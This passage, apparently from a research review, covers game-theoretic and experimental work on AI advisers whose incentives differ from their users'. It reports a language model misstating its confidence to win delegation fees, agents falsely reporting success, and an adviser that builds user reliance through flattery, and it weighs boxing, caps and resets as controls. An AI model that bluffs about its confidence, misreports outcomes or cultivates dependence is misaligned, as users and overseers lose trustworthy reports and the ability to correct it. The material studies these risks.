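If she took its figure at face value, the agent would report x + 0.1. If she subtracted 0.1 to correct for this, it would add 0.2. She therefore can't trust an exact figure, but she can trust "below 0.3" or "above 0.3". She spends 0.15 when she hears "below 0.3" and 0.65 when she hears "above 0.3", the middle of each range. If x is exactly 0.3, the agent would like her to spend 0.4, which is halfway between those amounts. It prefers 0.15 for any smaller x and 0.65 for any larger x, so it never gains by naming the wrong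 range.

For a bias of b, the same reasoning puts the cutoff at 1/2 − 2b. At b = 0.25 the cutoff reaches 0, the lower range disappears, and nothing the agent says is informative. With a smaller bias, it can distinguish more ranges:

| Agent's bias | Ranges it can credibly distinguish, at most | Her average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any exact figure | 0 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 |
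| 0.1 | 2 | 0.031 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0.083 |

These are the best cases. As with the folder, there is always another equilibrium, which economists call babbling, in which the agent's messages are uninformative and she ignores them.

The agent is worse off too. Its average loss is her average squared error plus b², so with a bias of 0.1 it loses 0.041. If it could commit to reporting x exactly, it would lose only 0.01. Even a biased agent would therefore gain from a way to make its reports checkable, such as a log it can't alter.

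Honest reporting is also easier when the right share has fewer possible values. Suppose it can only be 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4. An agent with a bias of 0.1 can then report the share exactly, because exaggerating by a whole step would move the human's choice further from what the agent wants than the truth would. This works for any bias up to 1/8.

Many agents gain from being used, whether or not that is best for the user. Such an agent can't credibly say "use me", but it may be able to say credibly which of two options is better. In Wolitzky's example, a seller has two goods and gains equally from selling either. Each good, like the buyer's alternative to buying, is worth a random amount between 0 and 1 to her. If the seller says nothing, she buys half the time. If it says which good is better, she buys two-thirds of the time, and both gain. A coding agent could likewise give honest advice on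 which of two jobs to hand over, even if its advice on whether to hand over any job is worthless. But the seller is honest only because it gains equally from both goods. If one were slightly more profitable, the seller might recommend that one even when the other was better.

### The Confidence Game

Coding agents often state how confident they are, and users rely on this to decide what to delegate. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, model an agent that earns a fee whenever the user delegates, whether or not it succeeds. In each of two rounds:

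1. The agent learns whether the task is easy or hard for it. In their main experiment, it succeeds at 85% of easy tasks and 15% of hard ones.
2. It reports high or low confidence.
3. The user delegates or does the task herself. A finished task is worth 1 to her. Delegating costs her 0.1, and doing the task herself takes effort worth 0.5 but always succeeds.
4. If she delegates, she sees whether the agent succeeded. Otherwise she learns nothing about how it would have done.

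The human should delegate a task if the chance of success is above 60%, so she wants to hand over the easy tasks and keep the hard ones. An honest agent always reports the truth, while a strategic one reports whatever earns it the most fees. An able agent finds 80% of tasks easy, and a less able one finds 20% easy. She starts with estimates of how likely the agent is to be honest and to be able, and updates both after each round. She considers only the current task, so she never delegates just to test the agent.

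Suppose a shopkeeper thinks an agent is equally likely to be honest or strategic. If every agent were honest, she would delegate the easy half of her tasks and earn 0.625 on average, compared with 0.5 for doing everything herself. If strategic agents always report high confidence, three-quarters of reports are high, and two-thirds of those come from easy tasks. Delegating after a high report then succeeds 62% of the time, which is only just worthwhile, and her average falls to about 0.51. The bluffing removes 90% of what she would gain from delegating if every agent were honest.

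### When bluffing pays

Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting by strategic agents is never an equilibrium in this game. If the user believed every report was honest, she would attribute a failure after a high report to bad luck. Strategic agents would then start to bluff, because a bluff would earn the fee without harming their reputation.

In the last round, a strategic agent has no reputation left to protect, so if the user delegates only after reports of high confidence, the agent always reports high confidence. In the first round, its report depends on how a failure would affect her trust.

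If the human starts out 90% sure that the agent is honest and 90% sure that it is able, one failure lowers her belief in its honesty only to 75%, even if she knows that all strategic agents bluff. Because she will keep delegating, a good reputation makes bluffing safer, and a strategic agent bluffs on every hard task.

If the user starts with even odds that the agent is honest, a failure lowers her belief in its honesty to 13%, and she stops delegating. A bluff on a hard task fails 85% of the time, so the agent gains one fee now and loses an average of 0.85 of a fee later. It bluffs every time if it gives the first round more than about 46% of the total weight. A more patient agent bluffs on about 65% of hard tasks. At that rate, a low report leaves the user undecided whether to trust a high report in the next round. Making the agent still more patient only makes her less likely to trust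 it after a low report, and doesn't reduce the rate of bluffing.

The agent can also hide its weaknesses by reporting low confidence, because the user then does the task herself and never sees it fail. A strategic agent will report low confidence on easy tasks only if the user views low reports at least as favorably as high ones, which can happen only if she thinks fewer than half of agents are honest.

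### How a language model played

To test these predictions, Arghal and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, play the agent. They told it the chance of success on each task, so a false report could not be an honest misjudgement. They varied the user's starting beliefs and the weight on the first round, and collected 3,999 usable first-round reports.

The model reported high confidence on 98% of easy tasks and 56% of hard ones. The table shows how often it bluffed on hard tasks, with the equilibrium rate in brackets:

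| Weight on the first round | Her trust would survive a failure | Her trust would not survive a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 55% (100%) | 57% (57%) |
| 25% | 64% (100%) | 59% (57%) |
| 45% | 58% (100%) | 53% (57%) |
| 65% | 75% (100%) | 69% (100%) |

The model bluffed more once the weight passed the 46% threshold, as the theory predicts for a fragile reputation. But it followed the same pattern when its reputation was secure, although the theory predicts that it would then bluff every time.

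The prompt told the model that it was a strategic agent, that its reports need not be true, and that it should maximise its fees. The 56% therefore measures how the model played an assigned role, and is weak evidence of how often deployed agents distort their reports without such instructions. The experiment tested only one model and had no human participants.

A separate test used real mathematics questions, where the model had to judge its own chance of being right. It answered each question once without the game and once as an agent in it:

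| | Asked plainly | Asked in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 82% | 86% |
| Correct answers | 73% | 67% |
| Confidence when right minus confidence when wrong | 29 points | 14 points |
| Correct answers when confidence was 90% or more | 87% | 74% |

The last two rows matter most to a user, because she needs the reports to tell good answers from bad ones. In the game, 56% of reports were of complete certainty. The researchers could not explain why the answers themselves got worse, so something other than strategic reporting may have caused part of the extra overconfidence.

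### A wrong model of the user, or a failure to act on it?

In many cases, the model bluffed less than the theory predicts. This may be either because it predicted the user's response incorrectly, or because it predicted the response correctly but did not give the report that maximized its utility.

In the main experiment, the model had to state the fees it expected from each report, this round and next, before choosing one. In the 2,746 cases where its figures favoured one report, it chose that report 95% of the time. It was acting on its beliefs, but they were wrong. It estimated a 68% chance that the user would delegate after a high report when she was certain to do so. When its reputation was secure and the next fee guaranteed, it expected only 44% of that fee. An agent with the same aim and a better model of its user would bluff more.

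Arghal and colleagues got a different result when they had the model state how likely the user was to delegate after each report before making its choice. The model earned 18% less than the best possible reports would have. Its wrong estimates of the user's behavior accounted for 39% of that shortfall, and its failure to act on those estimates accounted for the other 61%.

The two results are compatible, because writing out the payoffs seems to have changed how the model decided. Wording also affected how often the model bluffed, from 56% of hard tasks in the main version to 86% in a version that described the game more briefly. A company could make its agent more or less honest through the wording of instructions that the user never sees.

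### What a sceptical user can recover

Arghal and colleagues also calculated that a user who took the measured reports at face value would lose 68% of what she could have gained from an honest agent, averaged over the starting beliefs. The calculation assumes that strategic agents always bluff in the second round, which the experiment did not test.

A user who knows how the agent reports and allows for it can recover only 29% of that loss. The other 71% can't be recovered because the reports no longer distinguish easy tasks from hard ones. But if all agents are strategic and more than 73% of them are able, a user who knows how they report but underestimates their ability does worse than one who believes every report. If fewer than 64% are able, the user who believes every report would be better off with no agent.

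Changing the agent's payoffs may do more. Suppose the shopkeeper pays the agent 0.1 for a success and charges it f for a failure. If there is only one task and it is hard, bluffing earns the agent 0.15 × 0.1 − 0.85f, which is negative once f is above about 0.018. The agent still gains from taking an easy task unless f exceeds 0.57, so a penalty only slightly above 0.018 makes honesty its best choice. But the shopkeeper has to notice the failures, and coding agents sometimes report success when they have failed. She also can't use payments to correct a bias that comes from the agent's training.

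### What a second opinion changes

If the shopkeeper can't check the agent's advice, she could ask another assistant. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) studies an adviser that expects this. The adviser wants her decision to match a target, which may be the truth or something that suits the adviser. It can predict what her personal AI would say, but it doesn't know whether she will ask. She decides by taking a weighted average of her own estimate and the advice she gets.

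Suppose a supplier's agent wants her to order 100 boxes. The right number is 80, which is also her own estimate and what her personal AI would tell her. She gives the supplier's agent the same weight as her own estimate, and her personal AI twice as much. The best recommendation for the supplier's agent depends on how likely she is to consult her personal AI:

| Chance that she consults it | Supplier's agent recommends | She orders if she doesn't consult | She orders if she does |
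|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 120 | 100 | – |
| 50% | 128 | 104 | 92 |
| 100% | 160 | – | 100 |

If she always asks for a second opinion, the supplier's agent exaggerates enough to cancel its effect, and she orders 100 boxes, just as she would without it. Only uncertainty about whether she will ask hinders the agent. Even then, whenever she doesn't ask, she orders more than she would if she had no personal AI.

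In general, let p be the chance that she consults her personal AI, and t the weight she gives it divided by the combined weight of her own estimate and the adviser. The adviser's smallest possible average squared miss is

p(1 − p)t² / ((1 − p)(1 + t)² + p) × (target − personal AI's answer)².

This is zero when p is 0 or 1, and rises with t. In the example, p = 0.5 and t = 1, so it is 0.1 × 20² = 40. The adviser misses by more if it can't fully predict the personal AI, because it can cancel only the part it foresees. A second opinion based on something the adviser doesn't know, such as the shop's own sales records, is therefore harder to cancel.

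The main weakness of the model is that she never asks why the supplier's agent recommends 160 boxes when everything else points to 80. In the cheap-talk example, the listener allows for the adviser's aims, so the adviser gains nothing by exaggerating. Real people probably allow for an adviser's aims more than she does but less than that listener does.

### How people combined two sources

Liu and Sinchaisri tested part of this with 69 people who played a city manager making forecasts. In each round, participants made a forecast, saw advice and then revised their forecast. The advice consisted of preset numbers labelled as coming from the city's AI system, a personal AI or a human expert. When participants saw advice from both AI sources, they gave a weight of 0.35 to their own first forecast, 0.37 to the city's system and 0.28 to the personal AI in their final forecasts.

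These weights give t = 0.39. If an adviser knew only that such a person consulted her personal AI half the time, it would typically miss its target by about 16% of the gap between that target and the personal AI's answer. If people average advice as the model assumes, a second opinion with that little influence barely restrains an adviser that expects it.

In some rounds, participants had to type a code within a few seconds to see the personal AI's advice. They obtained it in 51% of rounds with a four-character code and 25% with a ten-character code. Many of the failures with longer codes came from people who tried and ran out of time. Habits also differed widely. Twenty participants never obtained the advice in the ten rounds that required a code, and three obtained it every time. An adviser that learned a person's habits would be much less uncertain about whether that person would see its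 advice than these averages suggest, and in the model that uncertainty protects the person.

An adviser that aims for the truth can use the same method to help. In the last part of the experiment, the city's system sometimes erred on purpose, by as much as the personal AI but in the opposite direction, so that the average of the two would be exactly right. The final forecasts were off by an average of 24.9 with this method and 30.3 without it, but the difference is too uncertain to show that the method works (95% interval from 15.4 lower to 4.5 higher). Errors remained because participants gave some weight to their own first forecasts and did not weigh the two sources equally.

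If two advisers both know the truth, the shopkeeper can also check their reports against each other. Suppose two coding agents each gain from being used, and both can tell whether a job is too hard for them. She could announce that she will do the job herself if their reports differ. If one agent honestly reports that a job is too hard, the other then gains nothing by claiming otherwise. Wolitzky describes a general version of this argument, which requires a response to disagreement that both advisers dislike. But if both agents always claim high confidence, their reports never differ and, as in babbling, she learns nothing from them.

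## How reliance on advice changes over repeated use

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) argues that people who are free to ignore an assistant's advice in any one exchange can still form a habit of following it over hundreds of exchanges. The paper is objecting to **boxing**, a long-standing proposal to contain powerful AI systems by letting them answer questions but not act. Under boxing, even a biased adviser may seem safe because the person can always ignore it. But someone who finds that an assistant's driving directions are usually right stops checking them, and a year later she follows every turn and couldn't find the way alone.

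### Reliance that the adviser can change

In Oberman's model, a person does what the latest message recommends with probability ε, and otherwise does what she would have done anyway. After each round, ε changes to

ε′ = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε).

Here η measures how strongly the message builds reliance, and δ is the rate at which reliance fades. A flattering or engaging message has a high η, and a plain answer has an η of zero.

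Suppose every message has η = 0.10, and δ = 0.05. Starting from zero, reliance rises to 0.10, then to 0.95 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.185, then to 0.257. It stops rising when the amount that fades equals the amount the message adds:

0.05ε = 0.10(1 − ε), so ε = 2/3.

The gap between reliance and its limit of two thirds shrinks by 15% each round, so reliance reaches 54% after ten rounds and 64% after twenty. If reliance never faded, it would approach 100%.

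This equation does not include the quality of the advice, whereas in the Confidence Game a user could stop delegating after one failure. Oberman leaves quality out deliberately, to get guarantees that hold however bad the advice is.

### What a person can still guarantee

Oberman measures a person's power by the value she can secure through her own choices, whatever the adviser says. With her reliance held at its current level, each policy she might follow has a worst case, in which the adviser's messages leave her with the least value. Her power is the value she gets in the best of these worst cases.

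Suppose the shopkeeper can spend each day on a hard job worth 1 or an easy one worth 0. Without an adviser, she always does the hard job. If an adviser recommends the easy job, she follows the advice with probability ε, which measures her reliance. She can therefore guarantee herself an average of only 1 − ε per day, or 1/3 when ε is 2/3.

Her guarantee is just as low if the adviser always recommends the hard job. She then earns 1 every day but couldn't protect herself if the recommendations changed. The measure therefore describes how exposed she is, and Oberman's index of her total loss subtracts a separate credit for an adviser that helps.

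Oberman proves that greater reliance never raises the guarantee, whatever the person's goals, provided the adviser can recommend anything she could do herself and the results would be the same. This condition, called **Echo**, lets an adviser with more influence imitate one with less. If reliance rises from 20% to 50%, the adviser can use the first 20 percentage points as before and use the other 30 to recommend what she was going to do anyway. The worst it can do is therefore at least as bad as before.

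The result can fail without the Echo assumption. For example, if the adviser could send only tested instructions that worked better than anything the human could do alone, more reliance would raise her guarantee. Oberman considers Echo realistic for language models because they can write almost any text.

The theorem also assumes that she learns nothing from advice she doesn't follow. A real driver might infer traffic ahead from a recommended detour, then choose a third road. Such a driver loses no more than the model predicts, but Oberman leaves open whether the driver's guarantee falls steadily as reliance grows.

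### When building reliance pays

Suppose the adviser's reward is the user's approval. A plain answer gets the most approval for its content, and a message that builds reliance gets c less. But a user who already defers to the adviser criticises it less, which adds α × ε to the adviser's reward every round.

Consider one reliance-building message to a user who doesn't yet rely on the adviser at all. It loses c now and raises reliance by η in the next round, after which the increase fades at rate δ. With discount factor γ, the later gain is

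αη(γ + γ²(1 − δ) + γ³(1 − δ)² + …) = αηγ / (1 − γ(1 − δ)).

This is more than c when

γ > c / (αη + c(1 − δ)).

With α = 1, c = 0.1 and the values of η and δ used above, the threshold is about 0.51. Below it, the best policy is to give the plain answer every time. In Oberman's computations, an adviser with γ = 0.9 keeps acting to build reliance indefinitely and holds it at two thirds.

If reliance doesn't fade, the adviser does best to build it early and then stop sending messages, because each message raises reliance by less than the one before. With c = η = 0.1, the adviser stops once reliance reaches 1/3 if γ is 0.6, or 8/9 if γ is 0.9.

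The length of the relationship can therefore change the best policy even when the reward stays the same. In Oberman's main example, η is 0.01, γ is 0.95, and reliance returns to zero after each session. Sending a reliance-building message in the first round lowers that round's reward by 0.1 and raises the reward in every later round by 0.01. The discounted gain is 0.097 over fifteen rounds and 0.102 over sixteen, so the adviser never sends such a message in a fifteen-round session but does in a sixteen-round one.

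The change in policy is abrupt, but the harm at that point is small. In a sixteen-round session, only the first such message is worth sending, and reliance rises to 1%. If the sessions never ended, the same adviser would send 64 such messages and raise reliance to about 47%.

These figures depend on α, the extra approval that comes from reliance itself, which Oberman assumes instead of measuring. If α were zero, building reliance would never be worthwhile.

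### What a certificate, a cap and a reset can do

A one-time certificate does little to limit later losses. Suppose a regulator checks at launch that no message can shift the person's behaviour by more than her current reliance allows. Every message passes, because advice can only affect the share of her behaviour that follows it. Her reliance then grows, and Oberman proves that the starting level of reliance alone gives no useful limit on the eventual loss.

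A cap that the conversation can't change gives more protection. If something outside the relationship keeps ε at or below 5%, the shopkeeper in the example can always guarantee at least 0.95 per day. But even a small influence adds up when mistakes are permanent. Suppose one wrong step would permanently ruin the shop's database, and the adviser recommends that step every day. With ε at the 5% cap, the chance that the database survives fifty days is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. The adviser also still has a reason to build reliance up to the cap.

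A memory reset removes the incentive if sessions are short enough, as in the fifteen-round example. It doesn't undo earlier damage or limit the influence of an adviser whose user already trusts it at the start of each session.

The reset in the model restores the person's reliance to its earlier level, but clearing the assistant's memory may not do that. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked with a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. For one group, the chatbot kept nothing from one day to the next, yet reported uptake of advice rose over the sessions in every group, as did how competent and close the chatbot seemed. The increases were small (for uptake, about 0.08 standard deviations per session).

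Akbulut and colleagues also tested whether participants would accept impossible suggestions from the chatbot, and found no difference between the groups. They ran this test only once, after the last session, so it can't show whether over-reliance had grown.

The cap limits good advice along with bad, and the reset makes the assistant less useful because it forgets everything.

### When a helpful adviser should stay silent

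Conversely, people can stop listening to a helpful adviser. *When not to help* (Steyvers and Mayer, 2025) gives the example of a car that warns its driver about collisions every time she parks in her own garage, so she learns to ignore the warnings, including the ones she needs.

In their model, a user faces a series of familiar and unfamiliar decisions. Alone, she gets every familiar one right and 30% of the unfamiliar ones. The assistant's advice is always correct, and she follows it with a probability called her engagement, which changes as follows:

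- Advice she didn't need lowers her engagement by 30%.
- A mistake that she makes, or that the advice prevents, closes 30% of the gap between her engagement and 1.
- A correct decision without advice changes nothing.

If the human starts fully engaged, five needless warnings reduce her engagement to 0.7⁵, or 17%. On the next unfamiliar decision, she would have a 42% chance of being right with the assistant's advice, compared with 100% if it had given no earlier warnings.

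Steyvers and Mayer treat the problem as a POMDP because the assistant can't see the person's engagement, only whether a decision is familiar and whether she got it right. The assistant divides engagement into 20 levels and keeps a probability for each. Before each decision, it simulates what might happen if it advises or stays silent, updates its belief for each outcome, and repeats this several steps ahead. It then chooses the option with the higher expected discounted number of correct decisions. The designer doesn't have to set a penalty for needless advice, because the simulation already counts the later mistakes that such advice causes.

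In a run of 100 decisions that alternated between familiar and unfamiliar every 20 steps, the simulated user was right 91% of the time with this assistant, 85% with constant advice and 77% with none. Steyvers and Mayer then varied the settings, with switches between familiar and unfamiliar decisions now happening at random:

| Setting | Planned advice | Constant advice | No advice |
|---|---|---|---|
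| Standard | 86.6% | 83.6% | 65.1% |
| Engagement changes by 10% instead of 30% | 87.0% | 80.9% | 65.1% |
| User alone gets no unfamiliar decisions right | 92.8% | 87.5% | 50.5% |
| User alone gets 80% of familiar decisions right | 78.2% | 78.2% | 55.1% |

In the last row, she needs help so often that the best policy is to advise every time. Silence helps only when the assistant can identify decisions she would almost certainly get right.

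The study had no human participants, and its model assumes that the user can tell whether she needed the advice. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) offers some evidence that people disengage. After participants barely changed their minds in response to a recommendation that contradicted something they were nearly certain of, they revised their belief on the next task in 10.7% of cases, compared with 22.0% otherwise. But these responses were concentrated among people who seldom revised their beliefs anyway.

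Oberman's adviser could use a similar planner, since it and Steyvers and Mayer's assistant both plan around how willing the user is to follow advice. Steyvers and Mayer's assistant protects that willingness because it leads to correct decisions, whereas Oberman's adviser builds it because it leads to approval. A company that measures only how often people follow its assistant's advice couldn't tell whether it had built an assistant that plans for correct decisions or one that plans for approval.

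### When many people stop checking

Whether one person checks her assistant's work can also affect others. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) describes five ways of using AI. At one extreme, a user treats its answers as prompts for her own reasoning, and at the other she accepts them by default. In between, she may develop ideas jointly with the AI, audit its output before using it, or save her effort for high-stakes tasks. She switches strategies according to how competent the AI seems, how many errors she notices and how much work checking takes.

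Hila models the choice between responsible use and default acceptance as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person gains by not checking but all would be better off if everyone checked. For example, suppose two shops use AI to write entries for a shared product catalogue. Checking costs a shop 3, and each shop that doesn't check adds errors that cost both shops 2:

| | Other shop checks | Other shop doesn't check |
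|---|---|---|
| This shop checks | −3 | −5 |
| This shop doesn't check | −2 | −4 |

The figures are illustrative and show this shop's payoff. Whatever the other shop does, this one saves 1 by not checking. But if neither checks, each loses 4, instead of the 3 it would lose if both checked. With ten shops in the catalogue, each would lose 20 instead of 3 if none checked.

Hila adds that people also gain from working the way others do, even as quality falls. The value of delegating when n people do it is

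quality(n) / effort + r × n,

where r is the benefit of matching each additional person. Beyond some level of adoption, quality declines because errors spread and people become worse at spotting them. Treat n as a share of users, and let r be 0.5 and effort 1. If adoption rises from 20% to 90% and quality falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the value of delegating still rises, from 1.00 to 1.05. Hila calls this **lock-in**.

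Hila describes two other possible outcomes. A lasting minority of careful users may keep default acceptance from taking over, or institutions may require people to disclose their use of AI and show where their information came from. In small groups, an explicit agreement may be enough.

This is a theory without data, and it doesn't predict which outcome is most likely. The dilemma arises only when other people bear enough of the losses. If the shopkeeper fails to check a deletion of her own invoices, she bears the loss herself, so her interests don't conflict with anyone else's. She may still check too little because she misjudges the risk.

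### Do people learn how much to rely?

Researchers call it **over-reliance** when people accept incorrect advice and **under-reliance** when they reject correct advice, as *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) explains. Experience could reduce both, but only if people notice when the advice was wrong.

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people did ten rounds of each of three tasks with a simulated AI system that was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about pictures. In each round, they either answered themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated the AI's chance of being right next time.

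Participants' estimates of the AI's accuracy moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule requires. Suppose someone thinks the AI is right 80% of the time and holds this belief as firmly as if she had seen ten answers. After one mistake she should lower her estimate to 8/11, or 73%, but at half that rate she would lower it only to 76%. Participants also carried their beliefs between tasks. Those who ended one task with an estimate 10 points higher started the next one 3 to 4 points higher, although the AI's accuracy was different. For the same reason, a shopkeeper who likes her agent's product descriptions might trust it too much with her files.

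*The Belief Update Gate* (2026), by the same researchers, reanalysed the data and found that 67% of the estimates hadn't changed after feedback. Those that did change moved almost as far as Bayes' rule requires. Some people may have ignored the feedback or made changes too small to report.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments on repeated conversations with an adviser. People adjusted to the adviser's quality only when the researchers told them the correct answers. Without that feedback, an adviser that had always been wrong was as persuasive as one that had always been right. This supports Oberman's choice to leave quality out of the equation when users can't check the outcome, but it doesn't show that reliance grows by itself.

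Relying less on an AI's advice isn't always better. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right in 75% of trials. Participants overrode it in 28% of the trials where it was right and 39% of those where it was wrong. They therefore followed correct advice or overrode incorrect advice in about 64% of all trials. Following every recommendation would have raised this to 75%. Changing how the AI presented its advice affected how often people followed it, but not how well they told good advice from bad.

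The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra work, or if they had a favourable attitude to AI.

Data from real use are harder to interpret. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, users of Anthropic's coding agent give it more autonomy as they gain experience. This could reflect growing over-reliance or well-founded trust, and approval rates alone aren't enough to tell which.

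### Lost skills and changed goals

Oberman's model assumes that the person would do as well alone after years of advice as she did at the start. In practice, she may get worse. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) found that 61% of participants with an AI assistant used it mainly to get direct answers. When later tested on their own, they had a solve rate 11 percentage points lower than before they had the assistant, and a skip rate 11 points higher. Because they chose how to use the assistant, these results may partly reflect existing differences between them and the other participants.

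*Verification Learning Theory* (2026) proposes that people check an assistant's work less when they trust it, and that checking is how they learn and remember. If this leaves the shopkeeper able to complete the hard job by herself only 80% of the time, she can guarantee 0.8(1 − ε) per day. Resetting her reliance to zero then restores her to 0.8, not 1.

The human could also lose the habit of asking other people for advice. After five days, participants in two of Akbulut and colleagues' three groups felt less comfortable asking friends and experts for advice. All three groups used a chatbot, so something else could have caused the change. A three-week study of 1,400 adults included a group that didn't use one. Its main finding is the paper's title, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026).

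The other major omission is the effect of advice on what people want. Oberman judges every outcome by the person's original goal and leaves changes of goal to later work. If months of conversation led the shopkeeper to prefer the easy job, she would choose it freely, even with her reliance at zero. She would lose 1 every day by her original goal but nothing by her new one. Good advice changes people's goals too, so always using the original goal isn't a solution. For example, the shopkeeper might start to care about her customers' privacy after the agent explains what their records reveal. To distinguish this from manipulation, a model would have to represent how the advice changed her mind, which a single number for reliance can't do.
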